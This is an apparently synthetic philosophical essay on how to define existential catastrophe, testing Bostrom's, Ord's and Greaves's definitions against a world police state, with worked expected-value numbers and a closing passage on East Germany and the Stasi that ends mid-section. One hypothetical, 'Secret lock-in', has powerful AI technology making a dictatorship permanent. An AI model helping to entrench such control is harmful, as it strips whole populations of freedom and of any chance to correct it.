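# Whether a catastrophe depends on the values of those affected, with the police state as the test case

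## What counts as a catastrophe, and for whom

A catastrophe, in ordinary speech, is an event that brings very great loss. Philosophers and others who study threats to humanity use the word more narrowly, and they disagree about which events count. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many people an event would kill or how likely a society is to rebuild afterwards, and partly about value. Some people hold that a sufficiently terrible event is a catastrophe whatever anyone thinks of it, while others hold that it is one only according to certain values. Both groups also have to decide how much it matters that a society may recover, since recovery can take longer than a human life.

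A police state controls its population through surveillance, secret police and arbitrary punishment. A totalitarian regime is a police state that also tries to control economic, cultural and private life. The police state is a good test case because it may fall and, unlike an asteroid impact, can leave most of its subjects alive, some of whom prosper under it or support it.

Suppose a police state takes power in one country, lasts forty years and then collapses. A woman arrested by the secret police in the second year, who dies in a camp in the tenth, has lost everything. A man who was twenty-five at the start is free again at sixty-five, but he has lost the working life he would have had. Over a century or two, the regime is a grave setback for the country, which has to rebuild its courts, newspapers and universities but succeeds in doing so. Over the whole possible future of humanity, the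 regime is barely noticeable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes Derek Parfit's remark that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Forty years is at most one 25-millionth of that time.

People who agree on all the facts of an event can still describe it as a total loss, a grave setback or a small interruption, because they are counting different people's losses over different periods.

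### Scope and severity

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by scope and severity (which he then called "intensity"). Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Severity can be endurable or terminal. An endurable harm may be enormously destructive, but those who suffer it can recover or find ways of coping. A terminal harm either annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their "potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom used the term "existential risk" only for risks that are both global and terminal.

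An outcome can be terminal on this definition without being fatal. Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. His examples for a people are genocide, which several Indian nations suffered, and permanent enslavement. The prisoner and the enslaved people survive, but they have permanently lost a kind of life.

It follows that one regime can sit in several boxes at once, and Bostrom gave an example. He classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as a global endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it, and added that it could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. He was careful to say that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The same sorting, applied to the forty-year police state, looks like this:

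| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A student loses her university place over a joke and finishes her degree at fifty | A prisoner dies before the regime falls |
| Local | The country rebuilds its institutions | The regime destroys a minority, and nobody remains to carry on its language |
| Global | A worldwide regime of the same kind falls after forty years | A worldwide regime of the same kind never falls |

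The grid leaves open how long a recovery may take. In 2002 Bostrom counted "dark ages", even worldwide ones, as endurable if they are transitory, but he set no limit on "transitory". His 2013 paper suggests the scale he has in mind, since it describes a delay of several million years before humanity starts to make near-optimal use of its resources as brief. Every regime in recorded history is transitory by that measure, but a person can wait a few decades at most. Calling a loss recoverable therefore conveys very little unless one says by when and for whom. A usable notion of recoverability is the chance that a society regains what it lost within a stated time and for stated people.

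The phrase "the sort of life they aspire to" also makes the severity of a harm depend on the victims' own aims. When Bostrom redrew the grid in 2013, he added scopes that cover many or nearly all future generations, and he replaced "terminal" with "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The new wording doesn't mention aspirations. Someone who thinks a good life is simply the life one aspires to will see no difference. But people who grow up under a police state may learn to want only what it allows. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that someone has formed because their options were restricted. A regime that had taught its subjects to aspire to little might do them no terminal harm under the older wording, but it could still do them crushing harm under the newer one.

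### Potential, value and permanence

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is an event, from an existential risk, which is the chance that the event occurs. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. The essay also distinguishes both from global catastrophic risks, a broader and looser class that covers any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The risk of a worldwide police state that fell after forty years would belong to that class. Whether such a state could also be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition.

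Bostrom gave the best-known definition in 2013: an existential risk "is one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life ...".

"Desirable" is the openly evaluative word in this definition, and it makes "potential" evaluative too, since the potential is for desirable things. Bostrom gives "premature", which also looks evaluative, a factual meaning. It means before humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. "Drastic" is a matter of degree, and the definition states no threshold. The destruction of potential must also be permanent, a condition that hardly needs stating for extinction. On this wording, a police state that falls after forty years, or after four hundred, is not an existential catastrophe unless it leaves permanent damage.

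Bostrom accepts that his concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative, and he compares it with "democracy". One can tell that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy without making a value judgement, but some harder cases cannot be classified without one. He also says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, and that one might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

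The other standard definition, which Convergence Analysis quotes, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord: "An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." An existential risk is then "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The value judgement here is in the word "potential", though it is less plainly evaluative than "desirable". Ord deliberately declined to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential, but he writes in *The precipice* (2020) that losing it "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". One of these is a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

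Ord's definition also leaves out "permanent". It relies instead on "destruction" and "longterm", together with the idea of lock-in, a condition in which a regime or a set of values has almost no chance of being displaced. Ord counts cases in which the destruction is nearly complete and "there remains some remote chance of recovery", so his definition includes regimes that a strict reading of Bostrom's "permanent" would exclude. Other definitions drop "potential" and measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also considers and rejects a purely descriptive definition that counts only the extinction of the human species.

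Bostrom and Ord both measure loss against what might have been, rather than against how things were before. Ord gives the example of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may have ruled out most of what the child could have become. A police state that keeps its subjects fed and housed can harm a whole country in the same way, perhaps without many of them noticing. Measuring loss this way also makes it harder to keep values out, because one has to say what the child or the country would otherwise have become, and that this would have been better.

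### Three questions about values

Someone who says that the forty-year police state was a catastrophe "only relative to certain values" may be answering any of three questions:

1. Does the harm depend on what the affected people value?
2. Does the verdict depend on the values of whoever is judging?
3. Are there correct values that settle the matter?

People tend to slide from one to another, so it helps to see how far apart they are.

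A lifelong ban on foreign travel ruins the plans of a woman who wanted to be an explorer, but makes no difference to her neighbour, who never wished to leave the village. If harm consists in frustrated aims, the ban harms only the first woman, and the harm is relative to those affected. The verdict is still not a matter of taste, because a philosopher who thinks that frustrating strong preferences is bad holds this as a general truth, and a judge in any country who applied it would reach the same result about both women. Bostrom notes that an existential catastrophe would be bad on such a view, because it would frustrate a great many strong preferences.

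The values of the person judging a risk are a separate question from the values of the people it affects. Bostrom argues that because a risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, we have to choose a standard of evaluation before we can say how serious a risk is, or even what counts as one. The standard could be one agent's preferences, which makes sense for an adviser helping that agent decide. An adviser to the head of the secret police would then count the fall of the regime as a disaster to avoid. Bostrom instead uses "an ethically warranted assignment of value".

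Judges can also differ because they have different evidence, which is easy to mistake for a difference in values. In Bostrom's example, a cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion in it, even if it is empty. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, given what people knew then. More information reduces disagreements of this sort, but two people who know everything about the police state may never agree on how far order is worth having without freedom.

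That leaves the question of whether one of them is right. The phrase "ethically warranted" presupposes that some evaluations are better justified than others, but Bostrom declines to say which moral theory supplies them. He advises instead that if we are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have some reason to prevent it. He also imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on one, he argues, humanity would still face an existential risk, because the future that looked best might be dismally flawed. This argument makes sense only if unanimous approval can be mistaken. Anyone who denies that there are correct values would have to describe the danger differently, for instance as the chance that people would come to regret their wish.

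The three answers can be combined in more ways than the slogan suggests. A hedonist who thinks that pain is bad wherever it occurs can condemn the police state without asking the prisoners what they value, and will think the condemnation correct. Someone who doubts that any values are correct can condemn the same regime just as firmly by her own values, even if its subjects love it. A verdict that rests on values also need not be controversial. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. He expects general agreement that this would be a dismal failure, and it is hard to think of anyone who would disagree.

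### The thing threatened

Asking what the affected people value requires first deciding who or what is affected. Security studies, the part of political science that deals with threats to states and societies, calls the threatened thing the referent object. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an existential threat is always a threat to a particular referent object. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) reports that they defined referent objects as things that people see as existentially threatened and that "have a legitimate claim to survival". A referent object may be a state, a form of government, an industry, a nation, a religious community or a local species. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) treats humankind as a whole as the referent object.

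Survival means different things for a state and for a society. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver gives sovereignty as the test for a state and identity as the test for a society. A state without sovereignty no longer exists as a state, and a society that loses its identity fears that it can no longer "live as itself". A police state may keep its borders, its army and its seat at the United Nations for forty years while it dismantles the society it governs. Wæver observes that, to someone who thinks only of states, "societal security" could come to mean protecting the state from its own society, which is what secret police do.

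States, unlike people, can also exist again after they die. Kucherenko (2023), in *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, examines fifty states that the political scientist Tanisha Fazal classed as having died, meaning that they formally lost control of their foreign policy to another state. Thirty of them exist again. Poland, for example, disappeared in the partition of 1795 and returned after the First World War. Kucherenko concludes that "existential threat" is a meaningless concept when applied to states and should never serve as a reason for war. This goes further than his evidence. The Third Reich conquered most of the states on the list, and they returned because the Allies won, which nobody in 1940 could count on. No Pole who lost a country in 1795 was alive when it returned. But his contrast between states and persons holds, and it explains why "the country recovered" can be true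 when nobody who suffered the loss recovered anything.

Even when a catastrophe threatens the whole species, someone has to decide what counts as "humanity". Bostrom uses the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, because the biological category may not match what we have reason to value. Ord likewise does not use it to imply that only humans count, according to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

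One can use the idea of a referent object without the rest of the theory it comes from. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were mainly interested in how an issue becomes a security issue. In their account, a powerful actor declares that something is existentially threatened, and if the relevant audience accepts the claim, emergency measures become legitimate. This explains what people come to treat as a threat, but leaves open whether the thing is in danger or worth saving. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, Buzan calls his approach analytical and says that he is not taking sides. His favourite illustration is rocks from space, which he says are more likely to kill any given person than an aircraft accident is, but which no society treats as an emergency. He also says that the referent object is something "highly valued by a group of people", and the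 group may be a ruling party that highly values its own monopoly of power.

It is harder to find out what a whole society values. Wæver points out that a society, unlike a state, has no institutions that formally represent it, so anyone can claim to speak for it: "'society' never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for". The state usually speaks for it. A police state ensures this by silencing everyone else, so an outsider who wants to judge the regime by its subjects' own values has to rely on what they dare to say in public, or wait for survivors' accounts. Wæver knew of few exceptions. One was the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, when people accepted the unelected Civic Forum as the voice of their society, but he thought such moments lasted barely longer than seconds.

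## A world police state with a small chance of escape

Most of the states the Third Reich conquered were restored because the Allies defeated it from outside. No outside power could defeat a police state that ruled the whole Earth, so its subjects could regain their freedom only if it collapsed or they overthrew it. How bad its rise would be depends partly on how likely that is. Philosophers have imagined several regimes of this kind to test definitions of existential catastrophe, because definitions that agree about an asteroid that kills everyone can disagree about a regime that will probably last.

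Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe two world police states. In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming stops for decades and everyone dies. In Example B, a totalitarian regime also takes control of the Earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping it one day.

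Suppose an existential catastrophe is simply an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In Example A, that event is the eruption. By then, however, humanity has spent thousands of years with no prospect of anything better, and something would eventually have ended it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that the takeover did the worst damage, so the definition picks out the wrong event. They still like the definition for its clarity, and they advise people who mean extinction to say "extinction risk".

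Bostrom's definition does better with Example A, since the takeover permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. It has more trouble with Example B. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, because we would have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the others. But if humanity later escapes and recovers, it is odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent. People living under the regime would have to wait, perhaps for centuries, to learn whether the takeover was one.

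Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that potential isn't all-or-nothing. They propose to call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large enough share of the future's expected value. The takeover in Example B qualifies because it shifts most of the probability from good futures to bad ones. If something later removes the remaining chance of escape, they count that as a second existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of the expected value that was left.

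If humanity escapes, expected value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably one. A world police state followed by escape is therefore an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. This is a strange description of a disaster that humanity got over, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it useful. It captures both that people were right to try almost anything to avoid the takeover and that its effects turned out far less bad than they had reason to expect. The two events cancel only in the total, since a prisoner who died before the escape gains nothing from it.

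### Actual value and expected value

Greaves considers what happens if we define an existential catastrophe by the value that humanity actually loses, rather than by expected value. On that definition, nobody could be sure at the time of a takeover whether it was an existential catastrophe. If the regime had a 99% chance of lasting until extinction, the takeover would have about a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe. If the regime fell early, the takeover would never have been one. People could still sensibly work to reduce the risk, because risk is a matter of probability however we define the event.

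Greaves thinks this is a reasonable definition, but she worries that it covers too much. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The small delay changes who later meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Under the definition, your help was an existential catastrophe, because it caused the loss of most of the value of humanity's future. Greaves finds this only "a little strange", since you could not have known, and walking past might just as easily have had the same result.

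We could exclude the good deed by requiring that a catastrophe's harm occur within the event itself, as the deaths did in the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004. But this would also exclude the standard examples, because nearly all the value that humanity would lose through extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the centuries after the event. We could instead count only losses that follow fairly predictably from the event, but Greaves points out that this is close to using expected value anyway.

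Her version of the expected-value definition can be written as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value function, which assigns a number to each possible future. E(V) is the expected value of the future before we suppose that C happens, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value of humanity's continued existence, and α is the fraction of it that an event must remove to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. The benchmark assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some ethical theories deny.

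Some invented numbers show how the inequality works. Suppose a free future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a permanent world police state 2. A future in which humanity escapes is worth 90, because lives and time were lost under the regime. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a free future was certain before the takeover, so the starting value is 100. If the chance of escape is *p*, the expected value after the takeover is 90*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 88*p*.

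| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Catastrophe if α is 0.5? | Catastrophe if α is 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.88 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 46 | Yes | No |
| 90% | 81.2 | No | No |

If α is 0.5, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe when the chance of escape is below about 55%; if α is 0.9, the chance must be below about 9%. Two people who put the chance at 30% would agree that the takeover had destroyed 71.6 of the 100 units, and might still disagree, but only about whether to call it an existential catastrophe.

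On the same numbers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's claim that the end of hope is a second catastrophe holds only when hope makes up most of the value people have left. If the chance of escape was 10%, losing it lowers the expected value from 10.8 to 2, a loss of about four-fifths. If the chance was 1%, losing it lowers the value from 2.88 to 2, a loss of less than a third, which is too small to count as a catastrophe on either threshold. The claim would always hold if life under the regime were worth nothing, so it depends on how much good one thinks there is in such a life.

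### What the resistance doesn't know

An inequality about expected value needs probabilities, and Greaves asks whose they should be. She prefers evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence that a particular person has at a particular time. To decide whether an event would "bring about" a loss, we have to take these probabilities as they stand and work out what they become on the supposition that the event happens. We can't just ask whether the event would make people lower their estimates, because extinction would leave nobody to make them.

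There are two ways to do this, and Greaves distinguishes them with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime in their own lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner core knows this. If the rest of humanity finds out, is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

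Imagine a hundred equally likely worlds that fit what the resistance knows. In fifty the dictatorship is permanent, and in the other fifty the resistance will win. On the numbers above, the expected value is 46. Suppose that documents proving the regime's permanence are found in ten of the fifty worlds where it is permanent. In one of the worlds where the resistance will win, someone forges the same documents and everyone believes them.

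The first method, conditioning, is the ordinary way of updating on news. We throw out every world in which no documents appear and keep the other eleven. Ten of those are hopeless, so the expected value falls from 46 to 10. This is a 78% loss, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5.

Greaves thinks this is a mistake, because the catastrophe was the takeover and the documents merely informed people of it. She prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we ask of each world what it would have been like if the documents had appeared there. A world where the resistance was going to win becomes one where it wins despite a convincing forgery. Fifty worlds are still hopeless and fifty still hopeful, so the expected value stays at 46 and the discovery is not a catastrophe. If the documents would have made the resistance give up, imaging would count that loss, because the documents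 would have caused it.

The distinction comes from decision theory, where philosophers argue over whether to choose an action that is good evidence of a reward but does not cause it. Greaves does not hold her own view firmly here. She says that calling the discovery a catastrophe would not lead anyone to waste effort, because there is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

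Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which would also solve the problem. The objective chance of escape fell when the dictators took power and does not fall again when people read about it. But the chances cannot come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens has a probability of 1 at every moment, and no event changes it. We would need the kind of chance President Kennedy meant when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this could work, but it is hard to say which science's chances should count.

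Evidential probabilities also have a problem. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone knew it, everyone's evidence by 2023 would already include the takeover. Supposing that it happened would then change nothing, so by the inequality it would not be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the probabilities people had before it. This seems right, and it is what people do when they say that an event *was* a disaster.

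### Different evidence and different values

Greaves accepts that her verdicts depend on who is evaluating, because different people have different evidence. She leaves open whether the evaluator should be an individual speaker or humanity as a whole. As with Bostrom's cave and its possible lion, the verdicts differ because of what the evaluators know, not what they value.

Suppose an engineer who built the dictatorship's control system and a shopkeeper who knows nothing about it both accept the values in the worked example. Before the takeover, the engineer knows that the regime will be permanent and expects a loss of 98, while the shopkeeper puts the chance of escape at 50% and expects a loss of 54. If α is 0.9, the takeover is an existential catastrophe relative to the engineer's evidence but not relative to the shopkeeper's. Once the shopkeeper has read the engineer's files, it is an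 existential catastrophe relative to the shopkeeper's evidence too.

A minister in the new government has read the same files and also knows that the regime will be permanent. But he thinks order is worth more than freedom, so he assigns the permanent regime a value of 100 and a free future 40. By his value function, the takeover more than doubles the expected value of the future, which makes it an existential eucatastrophe. More files would not settle his disagreement with the engineer. Greaves's inequality doesn't settle it either, because using the inequality requires choosing a value function first. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say openly that by "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world, but they do not say what should happen if "we" includes the minister.

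### Why a possible recovery isn't enough

Ord's later definition refers to the destruction of humanity's potential rather than the loss of expected value. Greaves tests this definition with a case she calls Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch, which is close to Example B. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity goes extinct. There is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it.

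In the worked example, the takeover eliminates 97% of the expected value. Defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible would greatly understate this loss, because escape remains possible and potential would fall only from 100 to 90. Greaves also doubts that anything ever makes a good future strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. If we exclude such possibilities because they are so remote, we are already weighing futures by their probability.

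Ord considers another reading, on which potential is how well we would expect things to go if humanity took the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too. A world dictatorship is a catastrophe because we don't expect people to act in the best way. If every guard refused to report for work tomorrow, the regime might well fall by evening, but that is no comfort to a prisoner who has good reason to expect them all to turn up. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value.

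### Whether the loss must be permanent

The inequality does not require the loss to last. Greaves shows this with a case she calls Short-lived astronomical suffering, which she admits is unrealistic. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates more people than the total number expected to live after the year 2200, and gives all of them lives of unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

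If there are enough victims, this destroys as much expected value as extinction would. Greaves nevertheless suggests we might want to leave it out of the definition. The cases that worry people in practice, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship, lower expected well-being across the whole future, and she thinks a narrower definition would keep attention on them. She therefore adds a word to her preferred definition, which now requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

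"Permanent" can be taken in two ways here. If we measure from the 2020s, the loss is permanent because nothing that happens after 2200 gives the victims their lives back, so adding the word excludes nothing. The sadist's crime is excluded only if we ask, at each date, how much of the value *still to come* has been lost, since from 2200 onwards none has.

Greaves offers the condition to focus the discussion, and she doesn't claim that short-lived suffering matters less. Without the condition, a worldwide police state that fell after forty years could still be an existential catastrophe if it was cruel enough to enough people. Adding the condition rules this out, however cruel the regime was, provided that it left no lasting damage, because permanence is judged by what remains after the regime falls, and the people who died under it are by then in the past.

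The condition must also apply to expectations rather than to what eventually happens. Otherwise the puzzle of Example B returns, and nobody can say whether the takeover was a catastrophe until the regime has fallen or outlived everyone. On the evidence available at the takeover, a regime with a 1% chance of ending lowers the expected value of every later century, so the takeover meets the condition even if the regime later falls.

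### The same forty years by two value functions

The analysis so far has held the value function fixed and varied the chance of escape. We can also fix the facts and vary the values. Suppose everyone is certain that a world police state will last exactly forty years and do no damage afterwards. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that a year under the regime has zero value.

A woman of thirty-five who expects to live to eighty-five has fifty years left. The regime destroys 80% of the value if we count the free years she has left, but only 0.4% if we count the free years in a human future of ten thousand years. With α at 0.5, the takeover is a catastrophe by the first measure and far from one by the second, even though both calculations use the same probabilities and the same facts about the regime.

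On the personal measure, the regime takes more than half the value of the remaining life of anyone with fewer than eighty years left, which is nearly everybody, and more than 90% for anyone with fewer than about forty-four. On the scale of the species, it would take more than half only if humanity had fewer than eighty years left. These figures also depend on the assumption that a year under the regime is worth nothing. If such a year is worth half as much to the woman as a free one, she loses 40% of the value of her remaining life instead of 80%.

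A small yearly chance of escape leads to the same result, because it adds up over time. Suppose that, instead of lasting exactly forty years, the regime has a 1% chance of falling in any given year. It is then almost certain to fall within a thousand years, so humanity is almost certain to recover. On average the regime lasts about a hundred years, or 1% of a ten-thousand-year future. But the chance that it falls within the woman's remaining fifty years is only about 40%, and on average she spends 39.5 of them under it.

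The facts don't force us to use either measure. A person may reasonably care about her own life, the lives of everyone now alive, and the whole human future, and may give each some weight. But she can't work out those weights from how long the regime lasts.

### Whether "unrecoverable" still means anything

Arepo (2022) argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that there is little reason to separate recoverable from unrecoverable events once recovery is a matter of probability. Every serious setback makes a good long-term future somewhat less likely. On Arepo's preferred model, even the 2008 financial crisis slightly raised the risk of premature extinction, so a probabilistic reading of "unrecoverable" would cover the crisis as well as the world police state. Humanity's present prospects are also so hard to estimate that, on some assumptions, we may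 already be in an unrecoverable state. And Arepo finds it hard to imagine a totalitarian regime so secure that someone guided strictly by expected value would give up on the future. On this view, it would be better to estimate the loss from each event than to sort events into kinds.

Most of this is right, but it damages the expected-value definition less than it may seem to. Suppose the financial crisis removed 0.1 of the 100 units in the worked example. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape removes 97.12, nearly a thousand times as much. Arepo would reserve categories for differences like that between plants and animals, not differences of size like that between mountains and hills. But people still find "mountain" a useful word, and it doesn't mislead them as long as they remember that the cut-off is arbitrary, which Greaves also says of α.

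Her inequality would still apply if we were already in an unrecoverable state, because it measures the loss from wherever we are now. If other dangers had already reduced the value of the future from 100 to 10, a takeover that cut it to 1 would still destroy nine-tenths of what remained. Calling the takeover an existential catastrophe also doesn't imply that the resistance should give up. Raising the chance of escape from 1% to 2% would increase the expected value by nearly a third, from 2.88 to 3.76.

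Arepo's complaint about the word "recovery" is harder to answer. Writers on the subject use it for anything from rebuilding industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other planets, and Arepo thinks that only the prospect of reaching the stars matters in the end. After a world police state, "recovery" might mean that the camps have closed, that the courts have become independent or that humanity has returned to its best possible course. These could happen centuries apart, and a released prisoner will not choose the same meaning as a space planner. A probability of recovery is no use until we know which meaning it uses.

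### Futures that are neither wonderful nor worthless

In the worked example, the values fall near the two ends of the scale, with free and liberated futures worth 100 and 90 and a permanent regime worth 2. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, that the real range of futures does not divide so cleanly.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a rule of thumb that Bostrom called "Maxipok", under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule would be sound if every likely future were either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever we did. They call that assumption Dichotomy, and their first counterexample is a dictator who rules a perfectly stable world regime and could make it as bad as possible, as good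 as possible or anything in between.

A defender of Dichotomy might answer that any reasonably good society will improve until it is close to the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator might find out what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another defence is that how good a future can be is limited, so many different futures come close to the limit. But they see no similar limit to how bad a future can be, and without one, bad regimes would be spread over a long range instead of clustering near zero. They also think groups with different values may divide the future's resources between them, which could produce any fraction of the best possible result.

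MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the danger of following Maxipok with a milder case than the world police state. Terrorists have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently increase authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If a surviving free civilisation is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of creating the government into two parts, +1 from the higher chance of avoiding catastrophe and −5 from the worse future if we avoid it. Following Maxipok means counting only the +1, and therefore choosing the worse option.

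Greaves's inequality survives this objection, because it can be applied to futures of any value. But the objection weakens the idea that the events the inequality picks out are the only ones worth worrying about. Creating the world government destroys about 4% of expected value, which is far too little to be an existential catastrophe on any reasonable α, but 4% of the whole human future is an enormous loss. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied continuously.

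The objection also shows how much the result depended on valuing life under the regime at 2. Suppose someone thinks that life under a well-run permanent regime would be worth 60. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 60.3, and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe even if α is 0.5. The regime is just as hard to escape as before, and only the judgment of how good it is to live there has changed.

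Cotton-Barratt defends a more modest version of Dichotomy. In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objects that Maxipok was only meant as a heuristic, so we should ask how often it gives good answers rather than whether it has exceptions. He finds it plausible that *most* potentially permanent changes that would predictably take us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. A loss of that size would meet even the stricter of Greaves's two thresholds. If he is right, the invented 2 is a fair guess for a typical permanent police state, and the world government with its 5% loss is an exception. But his 10% is an evaluation, which he presents as an intuition rather than a finding, and the minister who prefers order to freedom would not share it.

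## East Germany: how long recovery took, and who did not live to see it

The police states considered so far, and the numbers attached to them, were invented. East Germany was a real police state that lasted forty-one years, from October 1949 to October 1990. Economists have since measured what its people recovered and how quickly. The answer depends on the measure used and on how old people were when the regime fell.

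### The police state in figures

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic, grew out of the zone the Soviet Union occupied after the Second World War. Its government founded the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, in February 1950 and greatly expanded it after a wave of strikes and demonstrations in June 1953. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. Together they made up roughly one in 75 East Germans.

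The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Stasi officers chose whom to approach and generally turned volunteers away. They very rarely forced anyone to inform. Some people agreed out of conviction and others for help with their careers.

Historians usually estimate that the regime imprisoned 200,000 people or more for political reasons. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, and others died along the rest of the border, though the total there is disputed. These counts leave out much of what the Stasi did, because it preferred methods other than imprisonment. Officers spread believable half-truths about suspects until their friendships or careers were ruined. People could be denied a university place or a promotion, and their relatives often got into trouble as well.

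Until the Wall went up in 1961, East Germans could regain their freedom by leaving, decades before the country as a whole regained it. About 2.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, many of them by crossing from East to West Berlin. The Wall closed this route, and from then until 1988 only about 0.1% of the population emigrated in an average year. A person's chance of regaining freedom therefore fell sharply in 1961. The country's chance probably fell too, since the regime was fairly stable for most of the next two decades.

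Opposition revived in the late 1970s and grew through the 1980s. Mass demonstrations began in the autumn of 1989, and the Soviet Union, which had used tanks against protesters in 1953, did not intervene. The Wall fell on the evening of 9 November. Protesters occupied Stasi offices across the country and saved many of the files that officers had begun to destroy. In March 1990 East Germans voted in the only free parliamentary election their state held, and in October East Germany became part of the Federal Republic of Germany.

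### What came back first

East Germany's institutions recovered in the eleven months between the fall of the Wall and reunification. West Germany's political and economic system replaced East Germany's almost at once, and since 1992 citizens have been able to request their own Stasi files. Few countries emerging from a police state can expect to recover as quickly. East Germany had a rich, German-speaking neighbour with working courts and a stable currency that was willing to take it over.

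Health recovered faster than income. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) reports that life expectancy in the East quickly caught up with the West after reunification. Economic activity began to catch up but then stalled, even though the West kept sending large sums of money. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) reports that in 1997 and 2002 average income in the East was still about 80% of the Western figure, and the unemployment rate was roughly twice as high.

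All these comparisons take West Germany as the standard. The regime took from East Germans the life they would otherwise have had, and the lives of West Germans over the same years are the nearest thing to a record of it. Life before 1949 is a poor standard for recovery because few would have wanted to return to the Soviet occupation or the Nazi rule that preceded it.

### Attitudes towards the state

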